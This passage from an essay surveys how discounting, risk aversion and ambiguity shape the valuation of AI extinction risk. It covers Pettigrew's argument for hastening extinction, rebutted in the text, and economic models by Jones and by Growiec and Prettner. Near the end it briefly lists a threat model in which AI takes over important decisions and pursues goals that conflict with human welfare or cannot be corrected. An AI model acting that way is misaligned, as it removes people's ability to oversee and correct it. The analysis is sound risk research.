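The order reverses at a discount rate of about 6.4%. It reverses again near 44%, because at that rate a catastrophe after the first few years hardly counts, and Profile 1 carries no risk until year 5.

For Profile 3, a 30% chance that a tenth of humanity dies at year 5, the expected loss also depends on how much value those deaths remove. If value is proportional to population and the population never recovers, the expected loss at a 3% discount rate is 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.15) = 2.6% of discounted future value. The loss is smaller if the population recovers.

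Choosing ρ can change a ranking, just as choosing a date can. But governments have at least debated ρ publicly for decades, and Profile 2 is worse than Profile 1 at every rate in the British guidance.

### Counting the same hazard twice

HM Treasury's L covers risks "not directly connected to the appraisal". The AI hazard is directly connected to an appraisal of AI policy, so L must exclude it in such an appraisal.

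If humanity faces a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−ht), and the future is worth 1/(ρ + h) instead of 1/ρ. The difference, as a share of 1/ρ, is h/(h + ρ), the same result as before. This calculation already accounts for the hazard, so an analyst who also includes h in the discount rate counts it twice and gets h/(2h + ρ), which is too low.

- Suppose all the other reasons for discounting come to 3%. Profile 2's share lost is 14.3%, but double counting gives 12.5%.
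- If the other reasons come to only 0.1%, the correct figure is 83% and double counting gives 45%.

The mistake matters most for people with low discount rates, who are also the most concerned about the distant future. One way to avoid it is to keep survival out of the discount rate. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, multiplies each year's discounted value by a separate survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards.

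Hazards unrelated to AI do belong in ρ, because AI can't destroy a future that a nuclear war has already ended. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government likewise discounted wellbeing by 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction from causes other than climate change. Anyone who uses that 0.1% in a study of AI should first subtract any part that represents the risk of extinction from AI.

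### Should a society prefer the present?

The dispute is mostly about δ. The mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose work in the 1920s is the basis of the formula above, called discounting future enjoyments "ethically indefensible" (cited in Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020, *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*). The usual argument for this view is that impartiality requires treating a headache as equally bad in any year, if everything else about the sufferer is the same.

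Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out two further arguments for a zero rate:

- Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that nobody else is affected. With a positive δ, the later life can count as the worse outcome, although it is better for Sarah and no worse for anyone.
- If δ applies to the past as well, a death in 1526 was worse than a death today. If it applies only to the future, people's priorities shift as time passes, and they can foresee regretting their own decisions.

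Over long periods, a constant discount rate also has results that few people accept. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives in 500 years. At that rate, one life today counts as much as about 39 billion lives then.

New Zealand Treasury (2024) accepts that a person may prefer pleasure now to pleasure in old age, but sees no ethical basis for discounting future generations in the same way. The distinction matters for AI risk because most victims of an extinction at year 5 would be people alive today, while almost all victims of one at year 100 would be people not yet born, who have no say in today's decisions.

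Defenders of a positive rate often argue that people discount the future and that a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. But it is hard to say what those preferences are. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a mean discount rate of about 33% a year for adults in experiments and a typical rate of about 5% in economists' models of whole economies. Future generations can't take part in experiments or vote, and the experiments measure how people trade off their own rewards, which is weak evidence of how much they think other people's deaths should count.

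A better argument for discounting later harms is that morality lets people favour those close to them. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, trace this idea to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world. Critics reply that such favouritism limits what we owe to strangers but doesn't make their lives less valuable. A fixed annual discount rate also represents this favouritism badly, because it gives a stranger alive today more weight than one's own grandchild in 2080.

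The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero rate demands too much. He calculated that, on plausible assumptions, the present generation would have to save more than two-thirds of its income for its descendants. Others have answered that faster technical progress or a higher γ lowers the figure. Arrow's objection is strongest when the sacrifice benefits people who will be richer than we are anyway, and much weaker when those people would never live without it.

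In climate economics, the choice of δ greatly affects the recommended policy. Dasgupta (2006) compared Stern's 0.1% with William Nordhaus's rate, which started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years. Stern estimated the damage from a ton of carbon at about $310, and Nordhaus at about $13. Using Stern's δ in Nordhaus's model raised his estimate to about $150. The British debate now covers a much smaller range. CETEx, a research centre that submitted evidence to the 2026 review, wanted δ to be zero. Freeman and Groom considered both 0 and 0.5% plausible and recommended keeping 0.5%.

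### Individual death and human extinction

Part of people's impatience comes from the fact that they may die. Growiec and Prettner ask how far this reason carries over to a whole society. In their model, each person dies with probability m a year, and humanity dies out with probability M a year. Someone who cares only about themselves gives next year's consumption a weight of

(1 − M)(1 − m)

and doesn't mind which of the two risks kills them. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can treat births as insurance against their own death. With a birth rate of b, the weight becomes

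(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

which is just 1 − M if births exactly replace deaths. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare gets the same result in the long run. If m is 1% and M is 0.5%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.5% a year and the planner at 0.5%.

This is a good reason not to use individual mortality to justify a high discount rate for society. It also implies that most of the impatience in the 5% and 33% figures comes from something else, unless people expect extinction very soon.

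Growiec and Prettner draw a more surprising conclusion, that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. That exception is wide, because lowering the risk is the whole purpose of such measures. How much the paradox matters depends on the size of the reduction, as a comparison at a discount rate of 3% shows:

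| Hazard | Gain from cutting one year's risk by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from removing the hazard for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 10 days | 4.8 years |
| 5% a year | 5 days | 21 years |

The gains are measured in discounted time. When the hazard is high, a small reduction of fixed size is worth less, as in Thorstad's model, but eliminating the hazard is worth more.

### What happens at a zero rate

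As ρ falls towards zero, exp(−ρτ) approaches 1 for every catastrophe, however late, so the discounted share lost approaches the probability that the catastrophe ever happens, which is the undated p(doom). In that limit, Profile 1 scores 10% and Profile 2 scores 100%, and postponing extinction by a thousand years would not change either score.

Counting lost years instead of a share doesn't solve the problem. In Profile 1, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting forever, so its expected future is infinitely long. Removing the whole 10% risk adds an infinite number of expected years, but so does removing a tenth of it, so the count doesn't show which is better.

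Chichilnisky and colleagues show that an undiscounted total makes sense only if the expected number of people who ever live is finite, which requires the chance of survival to fall fast enough. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the expected value of the future is finite in its scenarios as long as the yearly risk doesn't fall to zero. Its proof fails if the risk shrinks exponentially or if value grows exponentially without limit.

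This makes beliefs about the far future decisive:

- In Profile 2 the hazard stays at 0.5% a year, and humanity can expect to last another 200 years on average.
- Suppose the hazard starts at 0.5% but halves every 50 years. Humanity then has a 70% chance of never dying out, and its expected future is infinite.

The chance of extinction within ten years is 4.9% in the first case and 4.6% in the second, so no one could distinguish the cases using evidence from the next decade. At a 3% discount rate, the shares lost are 14.3% and 10.5%, a difference a policymaker could accept.

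One reply is that the future can't be infinite because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. That makes the sum finite, but its size is still a guess. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that if Stern's 0.1% annual risk of extinction stayed constant, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The author thinks the second figure is much too low, partly because the danger from superintelligence may pass once people have survived its arrival.

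Uncertainty about the hazard also has a large effect. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who gives equal credence to annual hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%. Using the average hazard, 0.055% a year, would give only 0.4%.

### Proposed remedies

The smallest change is to accept a tiny positive δ. Greaves cites Dasgupta's point that any positive rate will do, however small, if infinite sums are the only objection to a zero rate. But a rate of 0.01% makes an otherwise safe future worth 10,000 years, and 0.0001% makes it worth a million. Profile 1's expected loss is about 1,000 years at the first rate and about 100,000 at the second, and the argument for a tiny rate gives no reason to choose one rate over the other.

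Chichilnisky and colleagues prefer to discount only for the risk of extinction. Everyone who lives counts equally, and later generations get less weight only because they are less likely to exist. This is easier to defend ethically than discounting for impatience, but the accuracy of the result depends on the forecast of extinction risk over thousands of years.

A third proposal is to lower the discount rate over time. Martin Weitzman argued that people who are unsure which rate is right should average the weights that the possible rates produce.

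- Suppose 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right. At year 10 the weights are 90% and 61%. Their average corresponds to a single rate of 2.8%.
- At year 100 the weights are 37% and 0.7%, and the single rate is 1.7%. It keeps falling towards 1%, because eventually only the low rate gives the future any weight.

Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the discount rate rise, which set off a long debate. According to Greaves, most economists in that debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion but disagree about why it holds. A falling rate can lead people to make plans they know they will later want to reverse. The New Zealand Treasury describes a version in which the rate falls to zero. If the rate falls too quickly, the sum becomes infinite again.

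Other economists have replaced the discounted sum. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, requires that neither the present nor the future alone dictates how society ranks its options. One rule that meets this condition takes a weighted average of the discounted value and the value of the very long run. For extinction, with equal weights and a 3% discount rate, the rule averages the discounted share lost and the probability that extinction ever happens. The result is 9.3% for Profile 1 and 57% for Profile 2. The rule makes concern for the far future explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights and estimate the probability of extinction.

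Freeman and Groom's advice to the British government is less ambitious. They recommend a discount rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. After that there would be no standard rate, and officials would have to analyse the effects on people's welfare directly. For any project that affects later generations, officials would also publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that readers could argue about fairness separately.

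## Risk aversion: how much worse one very large loss is than many small ones

An expected loss treats a 1% chance that eight billion people die as exactly as bad as 80 million certain deaths. Many people think the gamble is worse, and "risk aversion" is the usual name for their view. The name covers four separate ideas:

- Flattening utility: extra money does less good the richer someone already is, so a person may turn down a fair bet.
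- Catastrophe aversion: a society may regard a thousand deaths in one disaster as worse than a thousand separate deaths.
- Risk-weighted expected utility: a person may give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.
- Ambiguity aversion: a person may prefer known odds to unknown ones.

A person can accept one form of risk aversion without accepting the others. For example, someone can be very cautious with money and still think ten deaths are exactly ten times as bad as one.

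### One disaster or many small ones

Suppose the loss from a disaster that kills a fraction x of humanity is xᵏ. If k is 1, the loss is proportional to the number of deaths. If k is above 1, one large disaster counts as worse than several small ones that kill the same number of people in total, and if k is below 1, it counts as less bad.

Profile 1 has a 10% chance that everyone dies, so its expected loss is 0.10 × 1ᵏ. Profile 3 has a 30% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, so its expected loss is 0.30 × 0.1ᵏ.

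| k | Profile 1 | Profile 3 | Profile 1 ÷ Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 33 |

When k is 0, all disasters count as equally bad, so only their probability matters. Ranking dangers by the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies in effect sets k to 0 for all disasters above that threshold.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for giving large disasters extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, quote his example of three environmental problems, each with an expected loss of 200 lives. The first kills 200 people for certain, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would address the third problem first, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more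 than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. The third problem is a million times as bad as the first at k = 2, but only a thousandth as bad at k = 0.5.

Sunstein's view is plausible because people depend on one another. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob. One option kills exactly one of them. The other has a 50% chance of killing both and a 50% chance of killing neither. Both options have the same expected number of deaths, but the village could cope only with losing one doctor.

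However, the extra harm to the village is further illness and death, which an analyst can count directly. Also setting k above 1 would count that harm twice. Extinction leaves no survivors to suffer in this way, so it is worse than eight billion separate deaths mostly because future generations are lost. Someone who cares about those generations can add their lives to the loss, as Kent did, and leave k at 1.

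Some risk theorists reject a k above 1 as unfair to people who die in small accidents. They think officials have a duty to save as many lives as they can with the money available.

- An agency can prevent either one accident that kills 100 people or 5,000 accidents that kill one person each.
- At k = 2, the large accident costs 100² = 10,000 and the small ones cost 5,000 in total.

The agency would save the 100 people who would die together and let 5,000 die separately, although each person who dies loses as much either way.

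A high k also favours concentrating risk on a few people. Suppose a planner must choose between Ann dying for certain and Ann and Bob each facing an independent 50% chance of death. Both options have one expected death. At k = 2, the expected loss is 1 if Ann dies for certain and 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if the risk is shared, so the planner would choose Ann's certain death. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes always conflicts with sharing risk equally. His proof assumes that people's risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) consider this a serious limitation for real catastrophes, where many people die together.

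The same conflict can arise with extinction. At k = 2, a planner would accept the certain deaths of up to 32% of humanity, about 2.5 billion people, to remove Profile 1's 10% risk. At k = 1, the limit would be 800 million. Few people who call extinction uniquely bad would accept the larger number of deaths, which suggests that squaring the death toll doesn't capture what they mean.

There are even arguments for a k below 1. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. The expected number of deaths is one however they divide themselves, but if they fly together, nobody is left to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to share a plane.

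### What surveys show

Most people who answer surveys about such choices don't favour a k above 1. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose as a social planner would. In 13 of them, people preferred the risk of a rare large disaster to frequent small ones. Three showed the opposite preference and three were mixed.

In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. A study of road accidents estimated k at 0.84, which makes an accident that kills 1,000 people about seven times as bad as one that kills 100. At that value, Profile 1 is still 2.3 times as bad as Profile 3.

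These results are weak evidence about extinction. Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the answers depended heavily on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in an epidemic that threatened 600 lives. The certain outcome was chosen by 72% of people when the options described lives saved, but by 22% when the same options described deaths. The subject also matters, since a study of nuclear accidents found that people gave large disasters extra weight.

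A low k may also reflect a failure of imagination. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each further death as the toll rises, a pattern they call psychophysical numbing. Someone who feels almost the same about 100,000 deaths as about 90,000 probably wouldn't defend that reaction on reflection.

Slovic and colleagues (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, doubted that any formula based on the number of deaths could capture an accident's effect on society. An accident is also a signal of what may come, so a small accident involving a poorly understood technology can alarm people more than a large train crash. But they were trying to describe that effect, and a planner could instead treat what the accident reveals as new evidence about future risks, without changing k.

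### Risking death for greater wealth

The γ in the discounting formula is also the coefficient of relative risk aversion. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses it to compare the wealth AI might bring with the risk that it kills everyone. The basic calculation involves only one person and one gamble.

Let c be the person's consumption as a multiple of today's level, and let death have a utility of 0. A year of life is worth six years' consumption. Jones bases that ratio on US figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. The utility of being alive is then

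- u(c) = 6 + ln c, if γ = 1
- u(c) = 7 − 1/c, if γ = 2

Both formulas give 6 at today's consumption and assign almost the same value to a small increase from there. They differ in how much value further wealth can add.

Now offer the person a gamble. They die with probability p, and otherwise consume c for the rest of their life. They should accept if

(1 − p) × u(c) > 6

so the highest acceptable risk is

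p = 1 − 6/u(c)

With γ = 1, a twentyfold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to about 9, which justifies a 33% risk of death. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 1 in 7.

| Consumption becomes | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 20 times | 33% | 13.7% | 7.7% |
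| 1,000 times | 54% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The difference arises because utility has an upper limit when γ = 2 but not when γ = 1. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, however rich the person already is, so a large enough increase can justify any risk short of certain death. With γ = 2, the first doubling provides half of all the utility that extra consumption can ever add, and a twentyfold rise provides 95%.

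Any γ above 1 imposes a limit. The highest risk worth taking for infinite wealth is

1/(1 + 6(γ − 1))

That is 63% at γ = 1.1 and 25% at γ = 1.5, so a modest disagreement about γ can decide whether a huge gamble looks reasonable.

How much risk a person should accept also depends on their consumption. With γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept up to a 29% risk of death for infinite wealth, and someone with twice the average only 7%. A decision to build a dangerous technology imposes the same gamble on both.

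For small gains, γ hardly matters. A permanent 0.1% rise in consumption justifies a risk of about 1 in 6,000 under either formula. An extinction risk of that size would mean about 1.3 million expected deaths among people alive today. Stefánsson points out that expected utility theory always implies some acceptable extinction risk in exchange for a 0.1% rise in world output. Some people find this hard to accept, but he notes that we run a small risk of death when we cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

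Jones adds up everyone's utility, so even a very high γ doesn't make one large disaster worse than many separate deaths. He treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike, and that their view could justify more caution about AI.

### When every catastrophe is the same total loss

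Suppose someone compares only extinction risks and thinks every extinction is equally bad. If the loss from extinction is C, a risk with probability p has an expected loss of p × C. Raising C multiplies every expected loss by the same factor, so the order of the risks doesn't change. Over ten years, Profile 1 therefore stays about twice as bad as Profile 2 at any value of k.

Risk aversion changes only how much extinction counts relative to smaller losses or gains. The table shows how large a cut in the chance of a tenth of humanity dying would be worth as much as a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction.

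| k | Equivalent cut |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 10 points |
| 2 | 100 points |

Someone who thinks every extinction is equally bad can therefore rank extinction risks by F(T) without choosing a value for k. But they do need a value to decide between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters.

### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, leaves the value of each outcome alone and changes how its probability counts. For a gamble with two outcomes, start with the worse one and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability:

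value = worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse.

- One option gives 30 extra years of healthy life for certain.
- Another gives a 50% chance of 100 extra years and a 50% chance of none.

The gamble's expected value is 50 years, but with r(p) = p² it is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25 years, so the person takes the 30 years.

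An obvious objection is that someone who takes the 30 years must simply value the later years less. Flattening utility can explain this choice, but it can't explain every choice that many people find reasonable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A person prefers

- a small benefit for certain to a 98% chance of it with a 1% chance of a large benefit and a 1% chance of nothing
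- a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one.

Let S and L be the utilities of the small and large benefits, and let getting nothing have utility 0. Under expected utility theory, the first preference requires 0.02 × S to exceed 0.01 × L, and the second requires the reverse, so no utilities satisfy both. With r(p) = p², the preferences are consistent if, for example, L is five times S.

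If extinction is the worst outcome, the same rule gives a 10% chance of extinction a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If losses are also proportional to deaths, Profile 1 counts as about 3.7 times as bad as Profile 3. This weighting makes preventing extinction more attractive, but it can do the opposite if some futures are worse than extinction.

### Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, addresses longtermists, who think that securing a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. Like many of them, he assumes that a future's value is its total happiness minus its total suffering. His unit is one year of extremely happy human life. The last column applies risk weighting with r(p) = p¹·⁵, under which a 50% chance of 100 units is worth about 35 units.

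| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a hypothetical charity lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. Its expected benefit is about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

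Under risk weighting, however, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so raising the chances of both does more harm than good. The best of the three options would be a charity that peacefully brought about human extinction, followed by doing nothing, and then by preventing extinction.

Pettigrew offers two reasons for letting such a rule guide moral choices. A risk-averse person might apply the same attitude to morality as to their own life. Or a decision-maker might have to combine the attitudes to risk of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the more cautious. Even risk-neutral people would then have to favour extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude instead that something is wrong with the longtermists' ethics, but he takes no side.

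With Pettigrew's values and probabilities, the result reverses if the exponent in r(p) is below about 1.4. It also reverses with an exponent of 1.5 if the miserable future is ten times less likely than he assumes. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery from a 1 in 100 million chance.

### The reply in The Monist

In a 2024 reply in the philosophy journal The Monist, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh first dispute the idea that a decision-maker should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew supports this idea with the example of a mountaineer who must decide in bad weather whether to lead a group on to the summit. Some of the group would rather turn back, and most people would agree that the leader should descend. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler explanation is that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without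 their consent. This duty would still let someone give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without first asking how the friend feels about risk.

They also show that following everyone's risk preferences can conflict with impartiality. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the preferences in Allais's puzzle.

- Policy 1 gives Ann the certain small benefit and Bob the 1% chance of the large one.
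- Policy 2 gives Ann the gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, and Bob the 2% chance of the small one.

Ann and Bob both prefer Policy 1. But their outcomes can be correlated so that either policy gives a 1% chance that one of them gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. A planner who doesn't care which person gets which benefit should be indifferent between the policies. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's preferences about risk probably don't show what is in their best interest.

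Future people raise a further problem, because today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. For example, a parent might be able to have a child now who would grow up to be cautious, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life. If the parent waits, a different child will have a satisfactory life for certain but grow up to love risk. Whichever child is born, that child's own attitude to risk would imply that the parent should have made the other choice. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) raises the related objection that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

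The most practical objection would apply even if Pettigrew were right about risk aversion. People who fear a long miserable future can try to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever their attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from that future to good futures is better than shifting it to extinction.

Trying to cause extinction could also make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that everyone would voluntarily stop having children, so the attempt would probably involve something like war, climate change or a reckless race to build advanced AI, which might leave humanity powerless without killing it. They concede that an earlier extinction might be preferable to a later one if those were the only options. Their argument is a good reason not to act on Pettigrew's conclusion, but it doesn't restore the case for preventing extinction above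 all else, since a very risk-averse person might still care more about preventing misery.

One of their examples counts against risk weighting itself. Civilisations on two planets, ours and another, have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias; otherwise both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², letting one civilisation continue is worth −2, which is less than the value of an empty planet, so a risk-averse planner would rather end it.

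Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet alone. Or it can wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting it reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there, and then die out. Under the theory, dying out now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, even though waiting might remove a gamble that the planner considers unacceptable. Waiting scores worse because the chance of leaving both planets empty adds an outcome between utopia and dystopia, which cuts the weight of utopia from 49% to 12% but that of dystopia only from 51% to 28%. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon the theory.

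### Unknown probabilities

The calculations so far use a single probability for each outcome. Someone averse to ambiguity would rather face a known 2% risk of extinction from AI than a risk that might be anywhere from 0.38% (the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament) to 3% (the experts' median).

Under a common rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility, a person calculates each option's expected utility under every probability they take seriously, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

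- A policy would remove the risk of extinction from AI but cost 2% of the value of humanity's future.
- If 0.38% and 3% are equally credible, the average risk is 1.69%. The policy costs more than it saves, so someone who maximises expected value rejects it.
- Under the maxmin rule, only the 3% matters, and the policy is worth buying.

A less cautious version takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. In this example it favours the policy if the worst case gets more than 62% of the weight. Both versions require a range of probabilities, so a forecaster who publishes only the average omits information that some decision-makers need.

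The rule is very sensitive to which forecasts count as serious. If one respected forecaster says 60%, that figure replaces 3%, and the policy looks worth adopting almost regardless of its drawbacks. A simpler maxmin rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, but it gives no guidance if every option could end in extinction. For example, building advanced AI might kill everyone, but not building it might leave us to die in a pandemic that the AI would have stopped.

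It is unclear whether most people are averse to ambiguity about disasters. Rheinberger and Treich report that in experiments involving losses or unlikely events, people often prefer unknown odds to known ones.

When the probabilities are unknown, Stefánsson suggests considering whether to wait for better evidence or to choose an option that is easy to change later. A temporary pause in AI development is easier to reverse than the deployment of a system that nobody could switch off. But waiting also has downsides, including deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure in the meantime.

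## Models that put AI risk in expected-loss terms

Several researchers have built models that weigh AI's possible benefits, including cures for diseases, against the chance that it kills everyone. The researchers take the probability of extinction as given and ask what people should do about it. The answers depend heavily on how each model values money and years of life.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

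In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and extinction has a constant hazard h. After T years, consumption per person has risen by a factor of exp(gT), and the chance of survival is exp(−hT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

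Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year with the AI raises consumption by a fraction g but brings a chance h of losing everything, so the society should stop when

h × v = g

For an average American today, a year of life is worth about 6 times annual consumption, and this multiple, v, rises as people get richer. Jones assumes that consumption grows 10% a year (g) while the AI runs, with a 1% chance of human extinction each year (h). In his model, the AI should therefore run until v reaches g/h, which is 10.

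- With γ = 1, v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4) ≈ 33%.
- With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%.

If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, v would have to be 5 or less for the AI to be worth running. Because v is already 6, the best running time falls from 40 years to zero, even with γ = 1. No one can measure the hazard precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, and Jones says both values are "completely made up".

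His second version replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk. A society decides once whether to adopt AI, which either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | Faster growth | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
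|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or more, extra money soon adds little to people's well-being, but each extra year of life is worth as much as any other. At γ = 2, longer lives would justify a risk of about 26% even without faster growth. The case for taking the risk then depends on medicine, so a society that could double lifespans without advanced AI would have much less reason to take it.

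A lower discount rate can raise or reduce the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lowers the death rate. Jones compares two discount rates for an AI that brings infinite consumption, with γ = 2. If the death rate stays the same, moving to the lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same move raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

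The 91% is sensitive to the choice of numbers. After allowing for births and deaths, the lower discount rate comes to 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it, so the future counts as 2,000 years with AI and about 180 without it. Part of the difference comes from a larger population, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of income people should spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and to which Americans responded by cutting economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

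US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. But even when avoiding a risk is worth that much, spending money on it is worthwhile only if the money reduces the risk. Jones also concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid-19.

In his model, people spend a share s of their income on safety for ten years, and then the risk strikes once. The chance of extinction is

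p(s) = p₀ × [1 − φ + φ × exp(−as)]

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction that money could ever remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. In the main case, p₀ is 1%, φ is a half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes a about 6.9. The best share balances the consumption people give up against the lives they expect to save:

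exp(as) = a × φ × p₀ × V × (1 − s)²

V is the present value of people's remaining life ten years from now, equal to about 122 years of consumption. The square comes from setting γ to 2. The solution is s = 15.8%, so people should spend that share of GDP every year for a decade, although this would only cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the main case | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
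| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Only the last row includes future generations, so the argument for spending doesn't depend on longtermism. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

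If the other values stay as in the main case, the best share to spend is zero when the initial risk is below about 0.24%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% a decade, which would justify no spending.

However, the formula assumes that spending 1% of a year's GDP, roughly $290 billion in the United States, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. If the best safety projects were funded first and reduced risk far more per dollar than that, some spending would be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate. The assumed effectiveness of spending is a guess, and it affects the answer as much as the probability of extinction does.

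### What a planner would give up to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take the view of a planner who cares about everyone's welfare. They divide the route to extinction into four steps, each with a probability that assumes the steps before it:

- p₁: AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people arrives.
- p₂: It takes over the world's important decisions.
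- p₃: Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄: Its goals are good at first, but go wrong later and cannot be corrected.

The total is

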